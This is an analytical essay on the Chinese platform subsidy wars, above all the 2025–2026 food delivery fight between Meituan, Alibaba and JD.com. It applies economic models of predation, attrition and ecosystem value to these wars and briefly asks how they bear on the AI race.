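# How Chinese internet companies fought subsidy wars, and what that suggests about the AI race

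## What a subsidy war is, and the cases examined

In a subsidy war, rival firms pay customers or suppliers to use them, at a loss, to gain market share. Chinese internet companies have fought several since about 2010, over restaurant vouchers, car rides, bicycle hire, groceries and delivered meals. The latest and most expensive began in February 2025, when the online retailer JD.com started delivering restaurant food. Its rivals were Meituan, the market leader, and Ele.me, which belongs to the e-commerce group Alibaba. By that summer, people in Chinese cities could get a milk tea delivered for one yuan, about 14 US cents.

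### Who paid for a cheap drink

Jie (2025), in *Who's Really Paying for China's Food Delivery Price War?*, described a drink order from 8 July 2025, using a screenshot from the manager of a franchise shop. The drink had a list price of 19 yuan. The customer paid 3 yuan, the delivery company added 9.60, and the shop gave up the remaining 6.40. The delivery company then deducted 6.61 yuan from the shop's 12.60 for delivery and commission, leaving 5.99 yuan to cover ingredients, cup, wages and rent. The manager thought the shop probably lost money on one or two orders in every ten.

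Larger coupons of a similar kind brought prices down to one yuan. On the weekend of 5 July, Alibaba's shopping app Taobao gave new users 18 yuan off an 18-yuan order and Meituan offered free milk tea, according to Sixth Tone's *Food Delivery Sales Frenzy Brings Bargains* (2025). A worker at one tea chain said the shop sometimes made less than one yuan a cup after costs.

Who bore the discount varied greatly from order to order. 北京商报's *叫停“倒贴抢市场” 外卖新规剑指平台内卷* (2026) describes a bill that a restaurant had posted online the previous summer. The food cost 42.90 yuan, of which the restaurant bore 27.90, the delivery company 14.99 and the customer 0.01. A state television report, 央视新闻's *外卖平台，不得如此“补贴”！* (2026), describes a case from Beijing's market regulator in which a restaurant received 1.25 yuan for a portion of dumplings priced at 18 yuan. The delivery company covered half the price of the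 July drink, while the restaurant covered nearly two thirds of the 42.90 yuan bill, although a customer would have seen much the same bargain in either app.

### The terms

Meituan is a *platform*, a company that connects separate groups, such as diners, restaurants and couriers, and earns money from their transactions. A *subsidy* here is money that a platform adds to a transaction so that one side pays less or earns more, like the 9.60 yuan on the drink or a bonus to a courier. The money comes from the company and its investors, not from government grants. Chinese usage also applies the word to the restaurant's share of a discount, so a heavily "subsidised" meal may have cost the platform little.

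Many restaurants on a platform attract diners, and many diners attract restaurants. This is a *network effect*, in which a service becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. Zhang and Song argue in the University of Chicago's *ProMarket* that it gives food delivery the characteristics of a natural monopoly, in which the winner takes everything. Yet they put market shares at the end of 2025, after the heaviest spending, at 48% for Meituan, 33% for Ele.me and 19% for JD.com. *Multi-homing*, or using several rival services at once, is probably part of the reason the market is still divided. A diner can keep two delivery apps on one phone and order from whichever has the better coupon. *China's Food Delivery War Escalates into Record-Breaking Subsidy Battle as Growth Slows* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Wang Puzhong, who runs Meituan's local business, complained that price-sensitive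 customers move between platforms and show little loyalty.

*Profit per order* is the revenue from one order minus its costs, including the subsidy. In food delivery it is small even without a subsidy war. According to Zhang's article for the business site TMTPost, platforms earned just over one yuan an order in 2024, on an operating margin of about 4%. The 9.60 yuan that went into the July drink equalled the usual profit on eight or nine orders.

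Chinese officials call this kind of contest *involution* (*neijuan*), meaning competition in which everyone puts in more and nobody gains. Kennedy, in *Involution and Industry Self-Discipline*, notes that the Chinese term barely existed before 2020, when students and young workers began using it to describe exhausting, fruitless effort. By 2025 it referred mainly to factories making more goods than anyone would buy, and to the price-cutting that followed. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which enforces competition, pricing and food safety law, applied it to food delivery when it proposed limits on subsidies in June 2026, according to City News Service's *Food-Delivery Price War That Served Up One-Yuan Coffee Faces New Curbs*. The term implies that nobody benefits, but customers who drank tea for one yuan did. Zhang and Song call the official campaign against involution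 "by nature, anti-competition" and expect it to help established firms collude.

A *shortcut* is a cut in safety, vetting, maintenance or testing that customers cannot readily see. Failing to check a restaurant's licence counts, but a late delivery or a cold meal does not, because the diner notices at once. *一个蛋糕引发35.97亿罚单？* (北京日报, 2026) reports that in July 2025 a customer in Beijing complained to the authorities about a fresh flower stuck into a cream cake. Inspectors found that the shop had a forged food licence and no premises, yet had been taking orders through an e-commerce platform. It is much harder to establish whether the platform missed the forgery because it was busy with a subsidy war.

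### The five wars

Group-buying sites sold vouchers for restaurants, cinemas and similar businesses at steep discounts if enough people signed up. A decade later, community group buying applied the idea to groceries. Neighbours ordered together through a local organiser and usually collected the goods the next day.

| War | Main firms | Approximate spending | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-buying coupon sites, from 2010 | Meituan, Dianping, Lashou, Nuomi and thousands of smaller sites | No reliable total; leading sites raised hundreds of millions of dollars | Most sites closed; Meituan and Dianping merged in 2015 |
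| Ride-hailing, 2014 to 2016 | Didi, Kuaidi, Uber | No reliable total; Uber put its own losses in China at about $1 billion a year | Didi and Kuaidi merged in 2015; Didi bought Uber's Chinese business in 2016 |
| Shared bicycles, 2016 to 2018 | ofo, Mobike | No reliable total; the two raised more than $2 billion between them | Meituan bought Mobike in 2018; ofo ran out of cash |
| Community group buying of groceries, 2020 to 2021 | Meituan, Pinduoduo, Didi, Alibaba, Xingsheng Youxuan | No reliable total; Meituan lost about 38 billion yuan in 2021 on all its newer businesses, groceries among them | SAMR fined five platforms in 2021; weaker firms failed or withdrew |
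| Food delivery, 2025 to 2026 | Meituan, Alibaba, JD.com | 150 billion to more than 200 billion yuan | Regulators intervened and the firms cut subsidies; all three stayed in the market |

For the four earlier wars, the spending column shows what firms raised from investors or lost across a wider division. Much of that money went to staff, advertising and, in one case, millions of bicycles, so only the orders of magnitude are safe to compare.

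Even for food delivery, the estimates measure different things. The lowest, at least 150 billion yuan over the four quarters to March 2026, is a business writer's calculation in 虎嗅网's *外卖大战一年账单* (2026). 央视新闻 used company filings to count 156.8 billion yuan of additional marketing expenses in the last nine months of 2025, and about 173 billion yuan of lost profit over the year. City News Service, citing the research centre 100EC, gives the same 173 billion as the amount platforms spent on subsidies. Lost profit differs from spending on coupons because a platform's profit also falls when it pays couriers more or collects lower commissions. 每经网's *补贴泡沫出清后增长超预期 美团三季报验证高质量修复成色* (2026) gives a total of more than 200 billion, but the article is full of praise for Meituan and doesn't explain its method. A cost somewhere above 150 billion yuan seems a fair reading, but how much of it reached customers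 as discounts is unknown outside the companies.

The end date is also unclear, because no company conceded. 汤 and 冯 count seven months, from JD.com's entry in February 2025 to the government's intervention that September (*外卖大战熄火，你点外卖的习惯是不是被养成了？*, 2026). The 150-billion estimate extends to the following spring. Meituan's local business was profitable again by the third quarter of 2026, with an operating profit of 5.7 billion yuan against a loss of 14.1 billion a year earlier (凤凰网财经, *美团Q3营收1156亿超预期，调整后净利18.5亿扭亏但略逊预期*, 2026).

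### What counts as evidence

Company accounts are the most reliable source for a firm's total losses, since listed companies answer to auditors and stock exchanges, but they are much less useful for measuring losses in one activity. 彻诺 (2026), in *外卖大战打了一年半，三家都说自己在好转*, compared the three delivery rivals' results for the second quarter of 2026 and found that each used a different measure. Meituan reported an operating profit of 5.67 billion yuan for its local businesses as a whole. JD.com reported a loss of 9.85 billion yuan on "new businesses", a division that includes property development and overseas ventures along with food delivery, and it had stopped publishing its number of delivery orders. Alibaba reported only that its economics per order were improving. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate profit per order for all three on the same basis, though that is the most useful number for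 judging whether thin margins lead to shortcuts.

SAMR's penalty decisions are the best evidence of what a platform did or failed to check, because the agency can demand records and has to justify the fine. In April 2026 it fined seven platforms a combined 3.597 billion yuan in the case that began with the Beijing cake. SAMR's general statements deserve less weight. *我国将规范外卖平台补贴行为 征求意见稿出台* (戴, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, relays an official inquiry's conclusion that platforms had used their capital to seize market share and dragged merchants into the discounts. SAMR announced this conclusion together with draft rules against such discounts, so it was also arguing for its own policy.

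Courts test evidence more strictly than anyone else on this list, but they decide narrow questions. A criminal court can establish that a Didi driver murdered a passenger, and a civil court can establish that ofo owed its users money. Neither has to decide whether years of subsidies led Didi to skimp on checking drivers or ofo to spend customers' deposits.

Academic studies are scarce, and the most useful one concerns restaurants' incomes. Jin reports in *China’s Food Delivery Subsidy War Erodes Merchants’ Profits, Study Finds* that a team under Zhang Jun, dean of the School of Economics at Fudan University in Shanghai, analysed transactions at more than 40,000 restaurants. In July 2025 the average restaurant had 7% more orders a day than a year before but 4% less income. The team estimated that profits fell by 1.7% on average as the war intensified from the end of April, and by as much as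 8.9% once it escalated in July. Those estimates assume that the profit margin on each order stayed the same; if it shrank, restaurants lost more. Zhang later told state television that restaurants under such pressure were bound to lower their quality, which may well be right but can't be tested with sales records.

Press reports that cite insiders are the weakest source, but often the only one for what managers intended. In the 虎嗅网 article, a Meituan insider said the company would tolerate a rival with up to 80% of its own daily orders. The same person put daily restaurant orders in early 2026 at about 65 million for Meituan, 50 million for Alibaba and 9 million for JD.com, in much the same proportions as the quarter before. That gives JD.com about 7% of the market, compared with 19% in the figures quoted by Zhang and Song. The two estimates may use different definitions, but a Meituan employee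 also has reason to make JD.com look small. Companies can also pay merchants to complain. *Dishing the dirt* (Feng, 2026) describes a Chinese media investigation which alleged that Meituan had paid merchants to expose a rival's practices, while facing similar complaints itself. The 42.90-yuan bill that the restaurant posted online is therefore best treated as an illustration, while the regulator's dumpling example comes from an official case.

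### Two limits

These five wars are famous for their huge losses and, in several cases, a scandal, which are a large part of why journalists and regulators examined them so closely. Anyone who studies only such cases will find that subsidy wars and shortcuts go together, whether or not one causes the other. A fair test would also need price wars that didn't harm customers, and safety failures at companies with comfortable profits. There are many other price wars to choose from. Kennedy describes them in Chinese steel, aluminium, cement and copper in the late 1990s, and several since then among solar panel makers.

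Five cases from one country are also a small sample, and they are closer to episodes of one long rivalry than to independent trials. Alibaba had money in all five markets, and Meituan fought or bought its way into at least four. The managers and investors had often faced each other before and remembered who had won. Chinese regulators could change their approach after each war.

Did losing money on every order push these companies into shortcuts, or did the shortcuts have other causes? How much of the answer applies to frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models and are also spending heavily to stay ahead of one another?

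## Why firms sell below cost and keep matching each other

The managers who spent 9.60 yuan subsidizing a single drink order presumably expected to recover the money, and economists have three explanations of how. In *predation*, the firm charges customers more once a rival has left. In a *war of attrition*, the firm recovers the money by winning the market, and each firm keeps paying because the other might give up tomorrow. In the *ecosystem* account, the firm recovers the money straight away from the customer's spending on its other services. These explanations predict different endings, so the Chinese wars can help to tell them apart.

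### Predation

*Venture Predation* (Wansley and Weinstein, 2023) describes predatory pricing as a two-step strategy. The predator first sells below its own costs until its rivals can no longer bear their losses and leave the market. It then raises prices above the competitive level and earns back what it lost, which economists call *recoupment*. Without recoupment, the predator loses money and only its customers benefit.

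The economist John McGee disputed this explanation in a 1958 study of the American oil company Standard Oil. A firm with 75% of a market sells three times as much as all its rivals together, so at equal costs it also loses three times as much. The rivals can shut down temporarily and return when prices rise, and new firms can enter too unless something keeps them out. McGee also thought a would-be monopolist should buy its competitors instead, because monopoly profits would then start at once. In 1971 Roland Koller reviewed 26 American cases that plaintiffs had won and that had an adequate trial record. He found seven attempts at predation, of which four succeeded, three of them through a merger or collusion. Koller acknowledged that firms that merge have little reason to sue each other, so court records probably miss many cases that ended in a merger.

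Didi roughly followed McGee's advice to buy the rival, but it fought both Kuaidi and Uber first. One plausible reason is that a company losing a billion dollars a year will sell for less, so the subsidies may have been partly a way of bargaining.

Later economists dropped McGee's assumption that everybody knows everybody else's costs. If investors can't tell whether a startup is losing money because of bad management or a rival's subsidies, they may stop funding it. Wansley and Weinstein give the example of cable television in Sacramento in the 1980s, where the incumbent cut its prices drastically and the newcomer's backers withdrew. A firm can also sell below cost in one city to frighten rivals away from others, or pretend that its low prices come from a new efficiency. Most economists now accept that predation can be rational, but American courts remain close to McGee's view. Since a Supreme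 Court decision in 1993, plaintiffs have had to show both that a firm priced below cost and that it could realistically recoup its losses, and almost none have succeeded.

Wansley and Weinstein argue that the investors who fund a subsidy war may profit even if the company never recovers its losses. Venture capitalists fund a startup, the startup sells below cost and takes the market, and the early investors then sell their shares to buyers who expect monopoly profits. Uber raised about $24 billion privately and lost at least $3 billion in each of the three years before it listed on the stock market. It reported no operating profit until 2023, but Benchmark, an early investor, made about $5.8 billion. This explanation fits the Chinese ride-hailing and bike-sharing startups, which also relied on repeated funding rounds. It fits the food delivery war much less well, because Meituan, Alibaba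 and JD.com were already listed companies spending profits from their existing businesses.

Ride-hailing is the best Chinese test of recoupment, since Didi combined with both of its main rivals. After Didi announced the Uber deal in August 2016, the price of its Hitch carpooling service in Beijing rose by 20% and the company cut subsidies in many cities, according to *Ride hailing giant Didi Chuxing raises prices in China's biggest cities* (He). Fortune (2016) reported a growing number of complaints from passengers. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, defended the increases, saying that Didi had invested billions and had yet to make a profit, according to China Daily's *Didi becoming just another cab firm after Uber buyout* (2016). Kalanick had a stake in the deal, but his point is fair. A fare that rises from far below cost to slightly below it recovers none of the earlier losses,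 so a higher price is evidence of recoupment only if it exceeds the cost of the ride.

The timing is also evidence against recoupment. ChinaTravelNews reported that Didi, Uber and two smaller rivals, UCAR and Yidao, were already cutting subsidies and raising prices while they still competed. Didi's price per ride rose by around 30% in Beijing and Shanghai. When the merger had only just become news, a full-time Uber driver in Shanghai told Sixth Tone that the allowance for completing 12 rides had fallen from 150 yuan to 40 in less than a year. In the same article, Bill Russo, a car industry consultant, said that fares could not go much higher because passengers could still take taxis, and that the merger's real purpose was to reduce the firms' spending on incentives. Didi did sell below cost and remove its rivals, but these reports show only that it began losing less money.

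### War of attrition

In a war of attrition, each side takes losses for as long as it stays in, and the last to quit wins the prize. *Wars of Attrition* (Levin, 2004), a set of lecture notes, traces the first models to evolutionary biologists studying conflict. Economists have since applied the models to industries where too many firms compete for too little business.

Suppose two equal firms are fighting for a market worth V = 100 billion yuan to whichever remains, and fighting costs each of them c = 10 billion yuan a quarter. If firm A stays a little longer, it keeps paying that cost for the chance that firm B quits and leaves it the market. A should stay if B's chance of quitting is above 10% a quarter and leave now if it is below. A is willing to do either only at exactly 10%, and the same reasoning applies to B. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm therefore quits at a rate of c/V,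 or 10% a quarter.

If each firm quits at a rate of 10% a quarter, the war ends at a combined rate of 20% a quarter, so it lasts V/2c, or five quarters, on average. Together the firms spend 20 billion a quarter, or 100 billion over five quarters, which equals the value of the prize. Each firm has an even chance of winning 100 billion and expects to spend 50 billion, so its expected gain is zero. *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011) derives the same result for animals contesting a resource.

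The average hides a wide spread. The chance that the war is still going after t quarters is e^(−2ct/V), which falls slowly.

| Quarters fought | Chance that the war is still going | Joint spending so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 20 billion yuan |
| 5 | 37% | 100 billion yuan |
| 10 | 14% | 200 billion yuan |
| 15 | 5% | 300 billion yuan |

About one war in seven lasts beyond ten quarters, by which time each firm has spent as much as the market is worth. Neither has made a mistake, because the money already spent can't be recovered. Each quarter, each firm faces the same choice of whether to spend 10 billion yuan for a 10% chance of winning 100 billion. This is the best explanation of why managers keep matching a rival long after outsiders have decided that the market can't be worth it.

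The same game has other solutions. One firm may quit immediately while the other never does, and then neither wastes anything. Which solution occurs depends on what each firm believes about the other, so a firm gains by appearing unwilling to quit.

When the firms are unequal, the weaker one can be more likely to win in equilibrium. In Levin's example, staying in costs each player 1 per unit of time, and the prize is worth 5 to one player and 10 to the other. Each player must quit at a rate that leaves the opponent indifferent between staying and quitting, so the player with the smaller prize quits at a rate of 1/10 and the player with the larger prize at 1/5. The player with the smaller prize therefore wins two times out of three, which Levin calls strange.

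He removes the oddity by assuming a small chance that either player is stubborn and will never quit. Suppose the market is worth 200 billion yuan to one firm and 100 billion to the other, fighting costs both the same, and each has a 4% chance of being stubborn. By Levin's formula, the weaker firm has an 80% chance of giving up at the start. Long wars should therefore mostly be between firms that look evenly matched.

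Levin also treats the case in which each firm knows what the market is worth to itself but not to its rival. If these values could lie anywhere between zero and 200 billion yuan, and fighting costs each firm 10 billion a quarter, a firm that values the market at 100 billion gives up after just under four quarters, while one that values it at 150 billion holds out for almost 13. The firm that values the market more always wins. Neither firm quits at random, though the timing looks random to an outsider who knows neither value.

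The group-buying war, which most of the sites did not survive, looks like a war of attrition. ofo is harder to explain this way. Levin shows that a firm should not plan to fight until its money runs out if both sides can foresee the date, because it would be certain to lose and would do better to leave at the start. ofo fought until it ran out of cash, so its managers probably expected another round of funding.

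The mergers don't fit the model, which allows a firm only to stay or to quit. Two firms that agreed on the first day to merge and split the 100 billion yuan would get 50 billion each, while fighting has an expected gain of zero. Firms often fight for a year or more before they merge, which suggests that each overestimates how long it can hold out, or that they need the losses to find out what the other will accept. None of the three food delivery firms has quit, either.

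Real firms also choose how much to spend. *Does Dockless Bike-Sharing Create a Competition for Losers?* (Zheng, Zhang and Nie, 2025) models this choice for bicycle hire. Each operator first commits to a goal, such as the highest profit or the largest market share, and then sets its fares and fleet size. If one operator goes for market share within a fixed budget, the others must do the same or be driven out. A small advantage in efficiency can then decide who comes out ahead. Even when every operator aims for profit, profits fall quickly as the number of operators grows. In this model, one aggressive firm is enough to start a subsidy war, even if nobody expects a monopoly at the end.

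### Ecosystem value

Ecosystem value is the profit a company earns in its other businesses from a customer it won in one market. Suppose a platform loses two yuan on a lunch but earns three when the diner later books hotels and takes out loans. The subsidy pays for itself even if the rival stays in the market. The American legal paper *Rummaging through the Bottom of Pandora's Box* discusses a similar practice, *contemporaneous recoupment*, in which a retailer with many products covers its losses on one with profits from the others at the same time.

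Chen (2026), in *Ecosystem Competition and Cross-Market Subsidization*, tries to prove that such subsidies can be permanent. The model has two firms in one market, an incumbent and an entrant. Each posts a price p, pays c to serve an order and gives the customer a subsidy s, so it earns p − c − s per order. Customers drift towards whichever firm offers more. The entrant also earns ecosystem value that grows with its market share, and ψ is the extra value from a slightly larger share. Chen assumes "for analytical clarity" that the incumbent has no ecosystem value. The incumbent is worth nothing if its share drops below a minimum.

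Chen's central claim is that when ψ is above a threshold, ψ*, both firms subsidise, sell below cost and lose money in the market they are fighting over. Neither recoups its losses later, and whichever stopped first would be worse off. This would explain involution as the result of each company choosing sensibly.

The proof fails for the incumbent. An earlier step in the paper has both firms setting price equal to cost, so p − c is zero and the incumbent earns −s on each order. At best it breaks even, by setting its subsidy to zero. With any positive subsidy, it loses money now to keep customers on whom it will never earn anything. Chen argues that the incumbent has to match the entrant or see its share fall below the minimum. But falling below the minimum is worth zero, while matching for ever is worth less than zero, so a profit-maximising firm would let the customers go.

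Chen's formula for the incumbent's subsidy gives the same result. It makes the subsidy proportional to how much the firm's value rises with its market share. The incumbent can always get zero and never more, so its value is the same at every share and its subsidy is zero. The entrant can therefore take the customers with a short subsidy that the incumbent doesn't match. After that it has little reason to keep paying, because customers in the model don't return unless the rival offers them something better.

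The paper also has smaller problems. In the equation for market shares, the entrant's subsidy *increases* the incumbent's share, which must be a slip, since a later equation reverses it. The two subsidy formulas don't follow from the conditions Chen derives them from. The proof of the central claim never uses the threshold, because it has the entrant subsidising whenever ψ is above zero. The paper then defines ψ* again with a different formula, which comes to about 0.15 under Chen's calibration, while elsewhere it treats ψ = 1 as the critical value.

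Even so, an incumbent could well find it worth matching an entrant if it has something to lose, such as a margin on each order or other businesses of its own. Meituan has both. Chen puts its 2024 operating margin at 36% on in-store and hotel services and 13% on food delivery, but the second figure is far above the roughly 4% that Zhang's article gave for platforms that year, so the split is uncertain. Chen says that the results carry over if both firms have ecosystem value and the entrant has much more, but doesn't prove it. If each diner were worth three yuan to each platform's other businesses, competition would probably push subsidies up towards three yuan, and diners would get most of the ecosystem profit.

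The evidence for Chen's argument is weaker than the intuition behind it. The paper sets out to explain why Chinese platforms earn lower margins than equally dominant American ones, but its own table shows the Chinese leaders earning higher margins. The overall margin is 10% for the Chinese leader in food delivery and 1% for the American leader, and in ride-hailing the figures are 15% and 4%. Chen also cites the food delivery war as a case in which no firm had moderated its subsidies after six months. The firms have since done so, and Meituan's local business is profitable again, but regulators pressed all three firms, so it is hard to say what they would have done alone. The argument depends most on how much of a diner's other spending a cheap lunch causes. Chen concedes that nobody can observe this directly, and some of those diners would have booked the hotel anyway.

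### A rival that brought in customers

Predation and attrition make sense only if a firm is better off when its rival leaves. Investors usually argue that it is, because network effects are supposed to leave a single winner. Bike-sharing in 2016 and 2017 offered an unusually good chance to test this, because ofo and Mobike entered different cities at different times.

*Market Expanding or Market Stealing?* (Cao, Jin and colleagues, 2018) compares 59 cities where ofo came first and Mobike followed with 23 where ofo had no such rival during the study period. Its method, difference-in-differences, measures how ofo's business changed in the 59 cities after Mobike arrived and subtracts the change over the same period in the other 23. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all the cities equally, such as a national holiday. The 59 cities were larger and richer, but ofo's trips had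 been following similar trends in both groups before Mobike arrived.

Mobike's entry raised ofo's trips by an estimated 50% or so (a coefficient of 0.408 on the logarithm of trips), though the data are compatible with anything from a rise of about 5% to more than a doubling. ofo's revenue per trip also rose, by 0.041 yuan on a list price of one yuan, and the proportion of free rides fell by 3.7 percentage points. These results are hard to reconcile with a simple price war, in which revenue per trip would have fallen and the proportion of free rides would have risen.

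Mobike might have picked cities where bicycle hire was about to boom anyway. To account for this, Cao and colleagues predicted when Mobike would enter each city from the dates of its eight funding rounds and from city characteristics fixed beforehand, such as population and terrain. Using the predicted dates gave a slightly larger estimate of the effect of Mobike's entry. Mobike did take customers from ofo, and the share of ofo's existing users who rode on a given day fell by just over four percentage points. But ofo gained enough new users to more than make up for the loss.

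Cao and colleagues explain this by how people look for bicycles. Someone walking out of a metro station will take either company's bicycle. They found that 30% to 40% of users had both apps, which is probably an underestimate. Each Mobike bicycle made a search more likely to succeed, so more people looked, and some of them found an ofo. Every ride also left a bicycle somewhere else for the next person. ofo could have put out all those bicycles itself, but its executives said that beyond a certain scale the average cost of each one rose, because moving and repairing them became harder to manage. Two firms could therefore cover a city more cheaply than one. The network effect depended largely on the total number of bicycles, whichever firm owned them, so ofo got part of the benefit of Mobike's spending.

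ofo's own spending mattered too. In a summary for the website VoxChina, Cao, Jin and colleagues (2019) report that in the days after Mobike arrived, before ofo had added any bicycles, ofo lost existing users and gained no extra new ones. The growth came once both firms were investing.

ofo supplied the study's data and still owns them, and it would not let the researchers publish even basic figures such as average trips. A research centre that bears ofo's name supported the doctoral studies of one of the researchers, Guangyu Cao. The paper has since passed peer review and appeared in the *RAND Journal of Economics* (Cao, Jin and colleagues, 2021), but outsiders can't rerun the analysis without ofo's permission. More importantly, the study measures trips, revenue and bicycles, but not profit. The data stop in September 2017, and ofo later ran out of cash, so more riders at slightly higher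 prices evidently didn't cover the cost of the bicycles.

So several firms may survive in a market without any of them making money, as Zheng and colleagues' model would predict. In bike sharing, more than one firm survived. *Minimizing Fleet Size and Improving Bike Allocation of Bike Sharing* (2022) compares three operators, Hellobike, Mobike and Didi. The largest fleet had the most rides per bicycle and the lowest cost per trip, so size still helped, but the two smaller operators were still operating.

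In Levin's fuller model of a war of attrition, the prize V is the difference between what the winner gets and what the firm that concedes gets. If users keep both apps, a firm that stops subsidising may still have a decent business. Suppose the winner's position is worth 100 billion yuan and the conceding firm's is worth 60 billion. The prize is then 40 billion, each firm should quit at a rate of 25% a quarter, and the war should last two quarters on average and cost the two firms 40 billion in total. If managers believe that only one company can survive, they will fight as though the prize were 100 billion, and the two firms will spend an average of 100 billion yuan in total on a prize worth 40 billion.

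## The food delivery war of 2025 and 2026: escalation and who paid

On 11 February 2025 JD.com announced that it was recruiting restaurants for a food delivery service. JPMorgan estimated that Meituan then had about 75% of the Chinese market and Alibaba's Ele.me about 25%. Couriers were delivering 80 to 90 million meals a day. Meituan's managers expected a fight of one to two years that might cost an extra 15 to 20 billion yuan in subsidies during 2025. They were roughly right about the length, but insiders later put Meituan's subsidies for the last nine months of that year at about 40 billion yuan.

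The forecast and the insider estimate both come from *One Year Into the Food Delivery Price War in China* (Wang, 2026), an English version of the article that gave the total of at least 150 billion yuan. Wang's sources include unnamed people at Meituan and an unnamed brokerage analyst, so Wang probably knows more about Meituan than about its rivals. Readers can check some of the account against company filings.

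### JD.com and Alibaba enter

JD.com entered meal delivery, a market in which it had no experience, after Meituan had begun moving into the rapid delivery of computers and electronics, JD.com's own territory. Felix Wang of the research firm Hedgeye thought JD.com's move was largely defensive, according to *JD.com's delivery clash with Meituan may worsen $70 billion rout* (Yang, 2025). JD.com announced more than $1.4 billion in discounts, waived commission for some restaurants and said it would hire 100,000 full-time couriers.

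By late April JPMorgan estimated that JD.com had about 5% of the market. The bank thought that at that scale the service could lose up to 18 billion yuan a year, equal to 36% of JD.com's operating profit for 2025. Its analyst Alex Yao did not think JD.com could sustain this. Investors disliked the contest, and the two companies' shares had lost about $70 billion in value since their March highs.

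Meituan was slow to worry about JD.com. Wang reports that one executive told an internal meeting to study how meals brought shoppers to JD.com's main site and to pay less attention to the number of orders. Subsidies briefly lifted JD.com to 25 million orders a day.

Alibaba's entry at the end of April alarmed Meituan much more. Alibaba added a rapid delivery service, Taobao Flash Sale, to its main shopping app, and Meituan's market share dropped noticeably in some cities. Meituan matched the subsidies. Senior managers who hadn't attended the company's monthly finance meetings for years began going to them to track how the coupons affected profits. By mid-June, little more than a month after it opened, Taobao Flash Sale was delivering nearly half as many meals as Meituan.

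Alibaba could also afford a longer war. Its *Announcement of the September Quarter 2025 Results* (2025) shows 573.9 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments after the most expensive quarter of the war. Meituan's *Announcement of the Results for the Three Months Ended September 30, 2025* (2025) shows 141.3 billion, enough to cover about seven more quarters of operating losses at that quarter's rate. JD.com was in the weakest position, with net cash down from 18.1 billion yuan at the end of 2024 to 4.5 billion, according to MNI's *JD.com Q3 results disappoint* (2025).

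### No upper limit

Early in the war, Wang reports, an Alibaba executive told a private investor meeting that the company's delivery subsidies would have no upper limit, because competitors must not find out where its limit was. This reason suggests that Alibaba did have a limit, but hiding it makes sense in a war of attrition, since a company is bound to lose if its rival can foresee when it will stop.

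Wang heard the remark second-hand, and it could have been a bluff to investors, but Alibaba's later spending suggests that it wasn't only that. According to 虎嗅网's *王兴承认美团股价不理想 市值蒸发2.2万亿港币* (2026), Alibaba announced a programme in July 2025 to spend 50 billion yuan within a year. Insiders estimate that its subsidies since April had reached about 70 billion yuan by the end of December.

Meituan responded in the first days of July by entering what it called "attack" mode (Yu, 2025, *Alibaba risks deepening $100 billion rout as turf war heats up*). It eventually delivered 150 million orders in a single day. Taobao Flash Sale reached 120 million on its best day in August, during a promotion for the "first milk tea of autumn". At one point that summer, the three companies together averaged more than 200 million restaurant orders a day, more than double the number before the war.

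Forecasters outside Meituan also underestimated how much the war would cost. In July, Goldman Sachs expected Alibaba to lose 41 billion yuan on food delivery over the twelve months to June 2026. From July to September alone, the profit of Alibaba's Chinese e-commerce division, which includes food delivery, fell by 33.8 billion yuan.

### What the accounts show

Meituan's core local businesses are food delivery, rapid delivery from shops, restaurant vouchers and hotel bookings. They made an operating profit of 14.6 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2024 and lost 14.1 billion a year later. Over the same period, the whole company's quarterly selling and marketing costs rose by 16.3 billion yuan to 34.3 billion. That increase was about as large as the extra subsidy Meituan's managers had expected for all of 2025.

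Marketing costs also leave out part of the subsidy, because Meituan deducts some of its waived delivery fees and courier-related discounts from revenue instead. Its delivery revenue therefore fell 17% while the number of deliveries grew. Dolphin Research's *Meituan 3Q25 Quick Interpretation* (2025) estimates that waived delivery fees cost more than 9 billion yuan that quarter, assuming Meituan would otherwise have earned as much per delivery as before.

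The brokerage analyst Wang interviewed thought that Meituan lost about 2 yuan on each order at the worst point, in the third quarter of 2025, and that its main competitors lost about 6. JPMorgan put Meituan's orders at about 71 million a day, or 50% of the market, with 42% for Alibaba and 8% for JD.com, according to Sixth Tone's *No Free Lunch* (2025). Those shares imply roughly 60 million orders a day for Alibaba and 11 million for JD.com. Multiplying each company's daily orders by its loss per order and by the 92 days in the quarter gives a total to compare with its accounts.

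| Company | Loss per order | Orders a day | Implied loss over 92 days | Reported result, third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meituan | 2 yuan | 71 million | 13.1 billion yuan | Core local businesses lost 14.1 billion yuan |
| Alibaba | 6 yuan | 60 million | 33.1 billion yuan | Profit of the Chinese e-commerce division fell by 33.8 billion yuan |
| JD.com | 6 yuan | 11 million | 6.1 billion yuan | New businesses lost 15.8 billion yuan |

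Meituan's food delivery business must have lost more than the 14.1 billion yuan that its local businesses lost as a whole, because restaurant vouchers and hotel bookings normally make money. The estimate based on JPMorgan's order count is close to that total, but it may be too low because the count appeared in late 2025, after the summer peak. If Meituan delivered 100 million orders a day, half of the combined 200 million, a loss of 2 yuan per order would come to 18.4 billion yuan over a 92-day quarter. Its other local businesses would then have earned 4.3 billion yuan, which is more plausible.

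The 33.1 billion yuan figure for Alibaba is probably a little low. Alibaba's e-commerce revenue grew that quarter, which should have raised profits and hidden part of the loss on meals, though the company said spending on technology and user experience also contributed to the fall in profit. 王 (2026), in *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI*, puts its food delivery spending that quarter at 35 billion yuan. The JD.com row is the least informative, because the company's new businesses include much besides meals. JD.com's managers said on the *Q3 2025 JD.Com Inc Earnings Call* (2025) that the food delivery loss had narrowed since the previous quarter, but did not give its size. The company's total marketing spending had more than doubled to 21.1 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *JD.Com Skids After Third-Quarter Profit More Than Halves* (2025).

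Insiders estimate that from April to December 2025 Alibaba spent about 70 billion yuan on subsidies, Meituan 40 billion and JD.com 35 billion, for a total of 145 billion. The three spent more than 10 billion in the first quarter of 2026. According to Sixth Tone, the Shanghai news site The Paper estimated in late 2025 that they had spent nearly 80 billion on subsidies and marketing that year. This looks too low, since the table implies losses of over 50 billion in one quarter even with the smaller order count. TechNode's *China's food delivery price war sees Meituan, Alibaba, JD.com incur $14B* (2025) gives a figure of more than 100 billion yuan for the second and third quarters together, which fits the insider estimates better.

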